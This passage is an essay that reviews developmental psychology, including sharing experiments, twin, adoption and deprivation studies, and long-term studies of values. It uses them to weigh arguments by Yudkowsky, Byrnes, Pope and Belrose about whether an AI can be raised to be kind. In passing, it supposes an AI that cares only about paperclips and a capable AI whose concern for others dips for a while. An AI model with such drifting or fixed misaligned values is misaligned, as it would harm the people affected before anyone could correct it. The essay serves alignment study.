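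In *I Should but I Won't*, Craig Smith, Peter Blake and Paul Harris (2013) found that children from three upwards said they ought to split a set of stickers equally, and that other children ought to as well. But the younger children kept most of the stickers, and children didn't share equally until they were seven or eight. A test of self-control didn't account for this change with age. In a second study, the younger children correctly predicted that they would favor themselves, so they hadn't intended to share equally and then given in to temptation. Smith and his colleagues concluded that children know the norm by three and give it more weight as they get older.

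If the value in question is being fair even when it means getting less, it appears several years later than the optimists suggest. By the earlier estimate of 13,000 moral corrections between the ages of two and ten, a child of seven and a half has already received about 9,000.

Fairness also develops differently across societies. Blake and colleagues (2015), in *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or reject it, leaving both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less than their partner. Rejecting offers that gave them *more* came later, and clearly appeared only in Canada, Uganda and the United States. Minding when someone else gets more may be close to universal, but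 giving up the bigger share for the sake of equality seems to need something that only some societies provide. Still, a child elsewhere might reasonably see no point in giving up four sweets because a friend got only one.

In *Universal Norm Psychology Leads to Societal Diversity in Prosocial Behaviour and Development*, Bailey House and colleagues (2020) studied adults and children in eight societies. How generously adults behaved in sharing games depended on what other people in their society judged to be right. The researchers also gave children new information about which choice was right. Children in all eight societies began to follow such information at similar ages, during middle childhood, which was also when sharing began to differ between societies. Children in all eight societies therefore seem to share a readiness to adopt the norms around them, even though those norms differ.

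### The detached lever

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky responds to people who proposed making an AI kind by giving it loving parents. The name comes from a science-fiction plot in which a captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship pass through solid asteroids, pries it loose and takes it back to his own ship, expecting it to work without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks a loving upbringing is such a lever, because it makes a child kind only by acting on machinery that evolution put there.

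He also explains why people overlook the machinery. Upbringings differ and everyone can see the differences, so people credit them with the result. The human brain is present in every case, hidden and much the same, and nobody gets to watch a loving family raise a child without one. (He suggests trying to bring up a fish as a Mormon.)

His main argument comes from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also sense the cold and link that sense to its fur. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when others are kind needs at least as much built-in structure as a child who would be kind regardless. So a developer who can't build kindness directly can't expect to build a system that becomes kind when treated well, which is harder. And if a system cares only about making paperclips, being raised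 by loving parents won't change that.

Children also do not simply copy what is around them. Yudkowsky gives the example of creole languages, which arise when children who hear a patchwork of half-languages end up speaking one with a full grammar. Linguists still argue about how much of that grammar the children contribute. His other example is the Soviet Union, where years of indoctrination failed to produce selfless citizens. He takes this to show that no known childhood makes people selfless, because humans have no inborn response that would make them so.

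The coat argument is weaker when applied to general learning. A program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than a table of millions of answers, even though the program's output depends on its input and the table's entries are fixed. If children become kind mostly through a general ability to learn, they may need little machinery specific to kindness. Yudkowsky was also imagining programmers who write an AI's responses line by line, whereas a modern language model learns its responses from human writing, including a great deal about how people react to love and neglect. That answers his doubt about where such responses could come from, but a model might reproduce them only as a novelist does, without being moved by anything.

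### Two stories about one childhood

Byrnes makes a more recent version of the objection in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He thinks Pope and Belrose's passage about parents combines two different explanations. In one, people have evolved drives that make them want to be kind, fit into their culture and imitate those they admire. In the other, parents and society gradually shape children into decent adults with rewards, punishments and control over their experiences. Byrnes leans towards the evolved drives, largely because of research on genetic differences between people. He finds crediting parents for kind adults almost as absurd as crediting them for adults with four-chambered hearts. He accepts that parents can do terrible damage through starvation, isolation or lead poisoning, but a child's kindness may still come mostly from its genes.

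The experiments used to favor him more than they do now. Before the ManyBabies result, anyone arguing for evolved moral drives could begin with the hill experiment, in which nearly all the six-month-olds chose the helper. That experiment is no longer strong enough evidence, and the newborn studies are too small to replace it. Toddlers' quick, unrewarded helping is better evidence that something in children makes them care about other people's problems, though by then they have had a year and a half of family life. The best evidence for inborn machinery may come from the much older children in the sharing experiments. They start following local norms at similar ages in very different societies, which is roughly what one would expect if children were born ready to absorb whatever norms they find. This isn't proof, since in most places children of seven or eight also spend more time with other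 children and take on more duties, which could explain the timing. Even on the most favorable reading, the machinery doesn't tell a child what fairness requires. Children have to get that from other people, so the heart is a poor comparison, since it has four chambers whether a child grows up in Senegal or Canada.

One of Pope and Belrose's several answers is that the inborn drives are simple compared with a large trained network, so a developer doesn't have much to reproduce. Byrnes agrees that they are simple, and guesses that the part behind compassion would fit into hundreds of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. But nobody knows what those lines are, and he doesn't see how a short solution helps if nobody has it.

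Another answer is that the drives matter less than they seem to, because most of what people care about is learned. Turner argues in *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022) that each brain learns concepts such as family or death for itself and stores them where the genes can't predict, so genes have to work through crude rewards. The sharing experiments fit this view better than the newborn experiments do. If five-day-old babies really respond differently to helping and hindering, the genome can access at least a rough version of a social distinction, perhaps through cues as simple as which ball moves by itself. Learning from crude rewards also requires the right rewards, so evolution still plays a part in this account, though a smaller one.

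The most important answer for AI is that developers can skip the drives and provide a training signal themselves. In a line Byrnes quotes, Pope and Belrose write that with AIs "we are the innate reward system." A developer doesn't need to know why a toddler picks up the clothespin if people can look at a model's answers and reward the helpful ones.

Byrnes replies that human ratings capture adults' preferences, which are themselves the product of inborn drives and decades of learning. He contrasts an adult's sense of humor with the drive behind laughter, which he suspects is an odd mix of hormones and poorly understood signals in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Ratings can teach a model which jokes adults find funny, but they contain almost no information about the drive.

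The difference could matter most in situations that no rater has seen. Someone who meets an unfamiliar kind of suffering can still wince at it and learn something new from that reaction, whereas a scoring model can only extend its past examples. But developers may not want to copy all the human drives, which also seem to include a taste for revenge and a willingness to keep both sweets. Adult judgments about good conduct may well be a better target than the drives behind them, because the same drives also produced the misconduct.

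Byrnes doesn't rule that out. He says he might even agree that ratings capture adult preferences well, and he presents his point as a narrow objection to one argument, not as a claim that AI is doomed. But if developers rely on ratings instead of the drives, the good results of childhood are no longer evidence that their method will work, because children got those results with the drives.

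## Twin, adoption and deprivation studies

Byrnes relies on research with twins and adopted children to argue that inborn drives account for most of what makes adults kind. This research estimates how much of the variation between people is associated with their genes and how much with the homes they grew up in. It challenges the view that parents mold their children's characters, but it supports Byrnes's claim about inborn drives less directly than he needs.

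### How the twin method works

Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of either kind usually grow up together. So if identical twins are more alike in generosity than fraternal twins, the extra similarity probably comes from the additional genes they share.

Researchers express likeness as a correlation, which is 1 when one twin's score can be predicted exactly from the other's and 0 when the other's score is no help in predicting it. They write it as rMZ for identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins. The simplest model splits the variation in a population into three parts. Heritability, A, is the share associated with genetic differences. The shared environment, C, is the share due to influences that make children in the same home more alike. The remainder, E, covers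 everything that makes twins from one home differ, including friends, illness, luck and measurement error.

Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, so rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C in common, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the rest follows:

- A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- C = 2rDZ − rMZ
- E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the correlation for generosity is 0.60 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 40 percent. The shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.40) − 0.60, or 20 percent. The remaining 40 percent is E, which covers the nonshared environment and measurement error.

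Because the first formula doubles the difference between two correlations, it also doubles the error in that difference. With 200 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on that 40 percent is about 11 to 69 percent, so only large samples or pooled studies give estimates precise enough to quote to the nearest ten points.

### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical. If they do, and this raises the twins' correlation by 0.05, the formula overstates heritability by 10 percentage points. In *Heritability*, a guide to this research, Byrnes points out that many people misread the assumption. It allows for identical twins getting similar treatment because they behave similarly, which counts as a genetic effect by definition. Studies of parents who are wrong about whether their twins are identical generally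 suggest that the assumption is reasonable.

Another assumption is that parents are no more alike genetically than two strangers. But people often marry someone who resembles them, particularly in politics and religion. Their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formula wrongly counts some of that similarity as an effect of the home.

The model also assumes that the effects of genes simply add up. But sometimes a gene matters only in combination with another, and fraternal twins share only about a quarter of such pairs. If combinations of genes accounted for 40 percent of the variation in a trait and the home for 10 percent, identical twins would correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.20. The formulas would then give a heritability of 60 percent and a shared environment of minus 10 percent, hiding a real effect of the home. Byrnes thinks this happens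 a lot with personality, partly because methods that read people's DNA directly find far less heritability for personality than twin studies do. He therefore trusts adoption studies more for measuring the effects of homes.

Genes and homes can also interact. Suppose half of all families prize charity and half despise it, and some children are born more conformist than others. The conformists become generous in homes that prize charity and stingy in homes that despise it. The twin method would count these differences as genetic, although the effect of the genes depends entirely on what the parents teach.

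Finally, a trait may be heritable because genes affect how other people treat a child. Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In a society that starved and bullied red-haired children, genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

### Kindness, morals and politics

*Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006) analyzed parents' ratings of 9,424 pairs of twins at ages two, three, four and seven. Prosocial behavior means acts such as helping, sharing and comforting. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (Hur and Rushton, 2007) used mothers' ratings of 514 pairs of South Korean twins. In 2002, Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman pooled 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behavior.

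| Trait | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behavior at age 2 (Knafo and Plomin) | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| Prosocial behavior at age 7 (Knafo and Plomin) | 61% | 3% | 36% |
| Prosocial behavior at ages 2 to 9, South Korea (Hur and Rushton) | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Antisocial behavior, pooled studies (Rhee and Waldman) | 41% | 16% | 43% |

These figures imply that between ages two and seven, the correlation fell from about 0.79 to 0.64 for identical twins and from about 0.63 to 0.34 for fraternal twins. Fraternal twins became less alike, though five more years in the same home should have kept them alike if parents' moral lessons gradually shaped how considerate children are.

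Some of the early likeness may have come from how parents rate their children, since a mother who thinks well of everyone will rate both toddlers highly. But teachers' ratings at age seven largely confirmed the low estimate for the effect of the shared home. The trend also appears when researchers observe the children directly. In *The developmental origins of a disposition toward empathy* (2008), observers recorded how 409 pairs of twins reacted when their mother or an examiner pretended to be in pain. Between 14 and 36 months, genetic effects grew and the effect of the shared home shrank.

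According to *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, parents' reports put the heritability of prosocial behavior at 60 to 69 percent at age seven, but an experiment that gave children aged seven to nine a chance to make up for another child's loss found no significant effect of either genes or the home. One choice in one game is a very noisy measure, and the model counts noise as variation that neither genes nor the home explains, so this result does little to refute the parents' reports. Still, the heritability of being described as kind may differ from the heritability of acting kindly when that requires a sacrifice. Kindness also includes several behaviors, which are related for different reasons. The review *Genetic and environmental contributions to children's prosocial behavior* reports that at three and a half, overlapping genes affect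 sharing and comforting, while the link between helping and comforting comes from the environment.

Twin studies of empathy bear on the difference between understanding a value and holding it. Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2020) pooled these studies in *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* and estimated a heritability of 48 percent for sharing other people's emotions and 27 percent for understanding them. The shared home accounted for about 12 percent of the variation on tests of understanding. So families seem to do more to make their children alike in how well they understand other people's emotions than in how much they share them.

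Callous-unemotional traits (a lack of guilt and empathy, and shallow emotion) show a similar pattern. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy*, a meta-analysis of 16 samples, found that genes and experiences particular to each twin had an influence, but found no effect of the shared home. The balance of these influences also changes as children get older. ACAMH's *Genetic and environmental influences on callous-unemotional traits vary with age* suggests that parenting programs might suit younger children and work with peers might suit adolescents.

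Abstract values are less well studied, and psychologists usually measure them with questionnaires. Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed the twin research on personal values in 2020 and found that genes influence these values, while the shared family environment has little effect. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of twins in early adulthood, put the heritability of environmental concerns at 53 percent. Studies disagree about the heritability of "moral foundations", the few basic kinds into which one theory sorts people's moral concerns. Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence of heritability in 2017. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later combined two twin samples and estimated it at 49 percent for concern with care and fairness and 66 percent for concern with loyalty, authority and purity. Part of the disagreement is probably due to method, because Zakharin and Bates estimated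 what related answers have in common, which removes much of the random error.

The home influences political attitudes for longer. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) compared twins across most of the lifespan. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes between the ages of 9 and 17, while the effect of the shared environment grew through adolescence. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among twins who had left their parents' home. Many teenagers seem to get their opinions partly from their household, then settle on opinions that suit them better once they move out.

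But upbringing does have some lasting effects. Byrnes cites later work by Hatemi and Rose McDermott in which the shared environment strongly affected which party people identified with, but not whether they were liberal or conservative overall. Religious affiliation follows the same pattern as party. Byrnes thinks children adopt a party or religion from the people around them, often never change it, and then find a place within it that suits their temperament. He also thinks homes matter most for options that a person might otherwise never come across, such as an obscure hobby, whereas everyone discovers lying and selfishness without help, tries them, and continues or stops depending on how it feels.

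These findings only partly support the optimists. Children raised Catholic often stay Catholic, at least nominally, so a lesson from childhood can last for decades. But how much children come to care about other people seems to depend much less on which family raises them, and that concern for others is closer to what an AI developer wants to instill.

### When parents treat identical twins differently

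A small shared environment doesn't rule out an effect of parenting, because parents don't treat all their children the same. If a mother is warmer to one twin and this makes him kinder than his brother, the formulas count the difference as part of the remainder rather than as shared environment.

Comparing families can't settle whether such effects exist, because harsh parents also pass on their genes, and difficult children provoke harshness. *Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins (LIST)* notes that genes explain a substantial part of the link between negative parenting and less prosocial children. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality in adulthood* (2025) similarly concludes that some of the same genes may contribute to both perceived parenting and maladaptive personality. Comparing identical twins avoids much of this problem, because differences between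 them can't come from the genes they inherited or from anything the whole family shares.

In *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) studied 227 pairs of identical twins, from a sample that over-represented families living in poverty. Mothers and fathers reported how harsh and how warm they were to each twin, and mothers rated the children's aggression and callousness. The twin who got harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous, and the twin who got more warmth was less callous. In *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) followed up part of the group, including 109 identical pairs, mostly in adolescence. They again found links between parenting and callousness, but many of their findings held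 only when the same person reported on both parent and child. They also cite an earlier study in which differences in discipline at age seven did not predict callousness at twelve, once the researchers allowed for how callous each twin already was.

Byrnes objects that in this kind of study the cause could run from child to parent. Parents find it harder to be warm to a defiant child, and identical twins can differ in temperament for reasons that have nothing to do with genes or parents, such as chance events during brain development. *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, which relied on observers instead of parents' own reports, found that children's genes influenced how intrusive parents were but not how warm. This weakens the objection slightly for warmth, but chance differences in the twins' temperaments could still affect how warm parents are.

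The best of these studies followed children for long enough to test the objection. *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2,232 British twins. When the twins were five and ten, their mothers talked about each of them for five minutes, and raters scored the recordings for warmth and dissatisfaction. One mother called her daughter "my ray of sunshine", and another said she wished she had never had hers. When the twins were 18, interviewers who knew nothing about the recordings rated each twin's personality.

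Across all the twins, one standard deviation more affection went with 0.18 standard deviations more agreeableness, the trait that includes being considerate. Between identical twins, the figure was 0.13. It was 0.15 after adjusting for behavioral and emotional problems at age five, which should account for much of the effect that difficult children have on their mothers. But when the researchers dropped the 147 families with evidence of maltreatment, it fell to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, while the effect on conscientiousness barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.12. *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health* reports an effect of similar size on conduct. The twin their mother was warmer toward at age ten had slightly fewer symptoms of conduct disorder at twelve than the other twin, with a standardized effect of 0.16.

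So parents probably have a small, lasting effect on character, and their effect on kindness may come mainly from families where something has gone badly wrong. These researchers measured affection and harshness, but none of them counted moral corrections, and a warm mother might correct her children just as often as a cold one.

### Adoption

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more directly, because adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their home from another. In 1984 Sarnoff Mednick and colleagues published a study of court convictions among more than 14,000 people adopted in Denmark. Among adopted sons, 13.5 percent had a conviction if none of their parents had one. The rate was 14.7 percent if only an adoptive parent had a conviction, 20 percent if only a biological parent did, and 24.5 percent if both an adoptive and a biological parent did.

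Living with a convicted adoptive parent apparently made little difference by itself, but it may have mattered more to sons who already had a convicted biological parent. This pattern held for property crime but not clearly for violence. It also leaves most outcomes unexplained, since four out of five sons of convicted biological parents had no conviction themselves. Agencies screened the adoptive families, so probably too few of these children grew up with a serious criminal for the study to detect the effect of such homes.

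Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed much younger children in 561 adoptive families in the United States. Toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behavior showed more callous behavior at 27 months, even though they had little or no contact with those mothers. But the inherited risk made much less difference when the adoptive mother had often praised and encouraged the child at 18 months. Effects at that age often fade, as they did in Knafo and Plomin's twins.

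According to Byrnes, adoption studies generally find that adoptive siblings are hardly more alike in personality as adults than strangers are, while biological siblings are about as alike whether they grow up together or apart. Since these studies don't depend on comparing identical and fraternal twins, gene combinations can't be hiding the effect of the home. Adoption studies are his strongest evidence against parental influence, and they rule out large, uniform effects of the ordinary differences between homes. Byrnes limits his claim to common middle-class ways of bringing up children.

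### Severe neglect

Conditions in Romania's orphanages fell outside that range. After the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, families abroad adopted many children who had spent their first months or years in institutions with very little food, stimulation or personal attention. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them in Britain, along with 52 children adopted within the country. Those who had left the institutions before six months of age grew up much like the British adoptees. Those who had stayed longer had far higher rates of inattention, autistic features and indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers, and for many these problems lasted into adulthood. About a fifth of this group had no significant problems at any assessment.

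More than a decade in a good home did not undo the damage, so the early environment can matter enormously. But the damage was mostly to attention and social relationships. Children who walk off with strangers have a serious difficulty, but they may still care about others.

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project came closer to testing concern for others. Its researchers took 136 young children living in institutions and chose half of them at random for foster care, which makes it the rare study here that doesn't have to worry about genes or about which children families picked. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that children with a history of institutional care were more callous at about twelve than children who had never lived in an institution. Among boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those who were not. The difference seemed to depend on how readily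 caregivers responded when a child was distressed. (The reviews agree that hardship matters without agreeing on a single pattern: *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct* counts institutional deprivation among several possible influences, and Malti and Speidel (2024), in *Development of prosociality and the effects of adversity*, describe the effects as multifaceted.)

If responsiveness to distress is what matters, the children were missing something other than moral feedback, since an adult can comfort a crying two-year-old without telling him that hitting is wrong. Institutions deprived children of so much at once that it is impossible to isolate the effect of a lack of correction, and an experiment to test it would be unethical.

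### Miller's case against shard theory

In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used heritability research to argue against shard theory, Turner and Pope's view that people's values grow out of crude inborn rewards plus learning. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory. He cited a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in which the average heritability was 49 percent, and studies in which political values were about 40 percent heritable and religious and moral values were also heritable. He argued that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards at birth and people learned their values from experience, heritability should fall as they gain experience. Instead it often rises, as it does for intelligence and for prosocial behavior between ages two and seven, though he acknowledged that it falls slightly for personality. He also cited brain imaging evidence of genetic influence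 throughout the cortex, including the regions that start out mostly random according to shard theory.

Pope replied that he had never expected values to be independent of genes, and that his own rough guess for their heritability was 50 percent. Shard theory is about how genes affect values. If people's inborn rewards differ, what they learn from those rewards will differ too. Pope cited the breeding of tame foxes as a sign that such rewards vary within a species, since otherwise breeders would have had nothing to select. He didn't see rising heritability as a problem either. An artificial agent that learns from rewards starts out acting at random, and its reward function influences its behavior more the longer it trains. A child's inborn rewards likewise continue to influence behavior throughout life.

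This is a good answer because rising heritability is what we would expect if, as Byrnes argues, people gradually drop the habits that suited life with their parents. We therefore can't use Miller's figures to distinguish a brain with many specialized moral instincts from a general learner with a few rewards that vary from person to person. The figures do count against a version of shard theory in which everyone has the same rewards and only experience differs, but Pope doesn't hold that version.

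Miller has a better point about what evolution can leave to the environment. Lungs need oxygen to develop properly, but they don't learn their structure from the air. Similarly, because every child meets faces, families and quarrels, genes could build a specialized response to them without specifying every detail in advance. If he is right, some of what looks like learning from scratch depends on a great deal of prior design. Heritability figures add little to this argument because it is about evolution.

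### What every child receives

Heritability concerns differences between people, so it can't show where their shared traits come from. Genes give people two arms, yet the number of arms has low heritability because most people with fewer lost one in an accident. Divorce is moderately heritable, although no gene encodes the idea of marriage. Byrnes uses both examples, and they weaken his earlier comparison of kind adults with four-chambered hearts. If all healthy children are born with a drive to care about others, twin studies would miss it for the same reason they miss the genes for arms.

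Twin studies nearly always compare people within one society, so they also miss whatever a culture teaches everyone. If every family in a society taught that slavery is wrong, that lesson would raise everyone's score without changing the correlations between twins. The experiments on sharing showed that children learn to turn down an unfairly large share in some societies but mostly don't in others. A twin study within any one of those societies could find that shared environment has zero effect and still miss this difference between societies.

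Almost every child gets moral feedback. Suppose that one family in a thousand gives none, and that growing up without it lowers a child's concern for others by two standard deviations, which is a severe loss. This would add about 0.001 × 2², or 0.004, to an ordinary variance between people of 1. Differences in moral feedback would then account for less than half a percent of the variation, and a twin study would report that the home hardly matters, even though every child needs moral feedback.

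The research provides much more evidence about the amount of moral feedback. Suppose differences in how much feedback families give explained the whole 3 percent of variation in prosocial behavior that Knafo and Plomin attributed to the shared environment at age seven. The correlation between the amount of feedback a family gives and its children's prosocial behavior would then be the square root of 0.03, or about 0.17. The true figure could be somewhat higher if the effects of gene combinations mask part of the home's effect, but not high enough to make the amount of feedback a main reason why some children are kinder than others.

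The premise that children need little moral feedback therefore holds only in a limited form. Above some unknown minimum, extra feedback from parents seems to change their children's lasting concern for others very little. There is hardly any support for the stronger claim that this feedback instills the concern. Children may need only a modest amount because they are born ready to care, or because comfort, friends and the surrounding culture supply the rest. A developer can't tell from these studies which of those an AI would have to be given. Even all of these influences together don't guarantee that concern. Identical twins share their genes and parents and hear much the same lessons, yet at seven their kindness scores correlate at only about 0.64.

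## Long-term studies: which values last and which change

To learn how often children who are kind at seven are still kind at 27, researchers have to follow the same people for years. They can then measure rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to one another, and mean-level change, which is a rise or fall in the group's average. Researchers express rank-order stability as a correlation between scores at two ages.

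Claims that values are stable often rest on correlations alone, but a correlation can be perfect even when everyone's values change. Suppose five children score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a test of kindness, and each scores one point lower ten years later. The correlation is 1 because the children are in the same order, yet they have all become less kind. The average can also stay the same when individuals change, as it would if the children swapped scores. To tell whether an AI is still as kind as it was in training, we have to measure how kind it is, which a correlation doesn't do.

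Correlations also tend to understate stability, because measurement error lowers them. People misread questions, or answer differently on a bad day. If 70 percent of the variation in a test's scores reflects real differences between people, its reliability is 0.7, and retesting people who haven't changed at all will give a correlation of only about 0.7. In general, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2).

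A Dutch study gives an idea of how much measurement error matters. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used data on 1,599 people aged 16 to 84, who answered questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. Scores from the first two rounds, a year apart, correlated at 0.53 on average. Over the full 12 years the correlation was 0.44. Few people overhaul their values within a year, so measurement error is probably the main reason the one-year correlation was below 1. Rounds three years apart correlated almost as well as rounds one year apart, which supports this explanation. If the correlation would be 0.53 even when nobody's values changed, the 12-year correlation, corrected for error, is 0.44 / 0.53, or 0.83. The true figure is a little lower if some people's values changed in the first year.

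With a correlation of 0.83, and scores that follow a bell curve, about 81 of every 100 people who start in the top half on some value will still be there 12 years later. If chance alone decided, 50 would be. (Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) makes a similar comparison with one-year retests for engaged couples whom the psychologist Kelly first questioned in the 1930s and again 20 years later, and concludes that their values were not perfectly stable.)

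### From childhood conduct to adult conduct

Questionnaires given to adults can't show whether a value goes back to early childhood. *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999) followed 32 American children from age four or five to 23 or 24. Observers watched each child in preschool for at least 70 two-minute periods and recorded every act of sharing, helping or comforting. They also noted whether each act was spontaneous or requested by another child.

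Children who spontaneously gave up things they already had were more generous later. In later childhood, they tended to donate more of the eight nickels they had just earned when left alone with a collection can. In their late teens, they were more likely to fill out extra questionnaires as a favor to the researchers. They reported more sympathy for others into their early twenties, and their friends agreed about the sympathy, though usually not about how considerate they were. Neither sharing on request nor spontaneous helping, which typically required no sacrifice, predicted later behavior better than chance. A preschooler's giving up a toy may therefore indicate more about the adult to come than a toddler's handing over a clothespin, which may indicate very little.

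This is still weak evidence. The average child shared spontaneously about 0.023 times per two-minute period, or roughly two acts over the whole observation period. With 32 people, a correlation of 0.40 has a margin of error from about 0.06 to 0.66, and the researchers tested many correlations, several of which only came close to significance. But a score based on two acts is so noisy that any real link would look much weaker than it is. *Prosociality from early adolescence to young adulthood*, which reviews this work, describes the consistency as significant but modest.

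Much larger studies have tracked misconduct. The Dunedin study in New Zealand began with 1,037 children born in 1972 and 1973, and *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure* reports that 94 percent of those still alive took part at age 45. Researchers asked about fighting, bullying, destroying property, lying, stealing and truancy at eight ages between 7 and 26, then grouped people by the pattern of their behavior over time. Among the 934 participants in *Life-Course Persistent Antisocial Behavior and Accelerated Biological Aging*, about 9 percent behaved badly from childhood onwards, 22 percent only in childhood and 18.5 percent mainly in adolescence. The remaining half never had serious problems.

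Some of these groups differ by definition, so convictions after 26 are a fairer test of whether conduct lasts. Between 26 and 38, people who had behaved badly since childhood had 5.3 convictions on average, compared with 1.1 for those whose trouble began in adolescence and 0.31 for the group without serious problems. *Research Review*, an assessment of the theory behind these groups, reports that the early and adolescent starters had offended at similar rates at 15. It would therefore have been hard to predict from behavior at 15 alone who would still be getting convicted at 35.

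The group sizes also provide a rough base rate for the argument from childhood. About 71 percent of the children with early problems largely outgrew them. *Association of subcortical gray-matter volumes with life-course-persistent antisocial behavior* reports that these people committed only minor, occasional offenses as adults, and that they were less likely than the persistent group to have parents with criminal records. About 27 percent of the children who started out well went through a bad period in adolescence. So early conduct tells us something about later conduct, but conduct often changes in both directions.

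That pattern fits what criminologists have long known about age and crime. Offending rises steeply in the early teens, peaks in the late teens or around 20, and then falls for decades. Terrie Moffitt, who worked on the Dunedin study, argued that many teenagers break rules to claim an independence that adults still deny them, and stop once they have it. If she is right, the values they learned as children may have persisted while they were breaking rules. But after age 26 the adolescent starters still had more than three times as many convictions as people who had never had serious problems, so for some of them the change evidently lasted.

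### How the average changes with age

Most research on values uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) lie opposite power and achievement. Independence, excitement and pleasure lie opposite tradition, conformity and security. The usual questionnaire for adolescents describes imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to each one. Researchers then subtract each person's average answer from each of their answers, so the scores measure how important a value is relative to that person's other values. If someone came to care less about every value by the same amount, their scores would not change.

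Children's values change in an encouraging direction. Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (2024), in *Middle childhood development in personal values*, questioned 298 children four times, a year apart, starting at about age seven. Benevolence and universalism became more important to them, while power and achievement became less so. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* finds much the same in the early school years.

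In adolescence this partly reverses. *Value Development during Adolescence* (Daniel and Benish-Weisman, 2018) followed 520 Jewish and Arab students in Israel from about age 13 to 16. Power became more important to them on average, and more of them lowered the importance they gave benevolence than raised it. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* (Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues, 2026) studied 465 students aged 15 to 18, three quarters of them boys. Benevolence became less important to them, and dominating others became more important. Their concern for nature also grew, so they weren't simply becoming more selfish. The change starts around the end of primary school. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) found that among 382 children first questioned at age 10, self-interested values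 rose over two years while benevolence and universalism held steady.

Concern for others recovers in adulthood. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people through their twenties and found that benevolence and universalism rose, although power rose too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German studies, an 18-year study of 1,209 peace activists and sympathizers and a 26-year study of 19,566 people from the general population. In both, concern for others grew with age and self-interest declined, and changes continued until about age 40.

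Prosocial behavior may follow a similar course. *Prosociality from early adolescence to young adulthood* cites some evidence of a gradual decline during adolescence and a possible rebound near its end. Together with the records on offending, this suggests that concern for others tends to weaken for a few years while young people are becoming much stronger, more independent and better at planning. If a very capable AI went through a similar dip, it could do lasting harm before any recovery.

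Rank-order stability, by contrast, mostly increases with age:

| Study | People and ages | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 382, from age 10 | 2 years | 0.39 to 0.77, depending on the value (corrected for error) |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 465, ages 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, ages 20 to 28 | 4 years, then 4 more | 0.69, then 0.77 on average |
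| Leijen and colleagues, youngest generation | Millennials | 12 years | 0.34 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues, everyone | 1,599, ages 16 to 84 | 12 years | 0.44 on average |

The rows aren't closely comparable, since the questionnaires differ and only some researchers correct for error. Still, other studies of adults also find values largely stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, describe the values of 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 as highly stable over three years. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a systematic review of 25 adult samples, finds moderate to high rank-order stability, even through events that might be expected to change people. It also finds small changes in averages, which seldom match what theory predicts.

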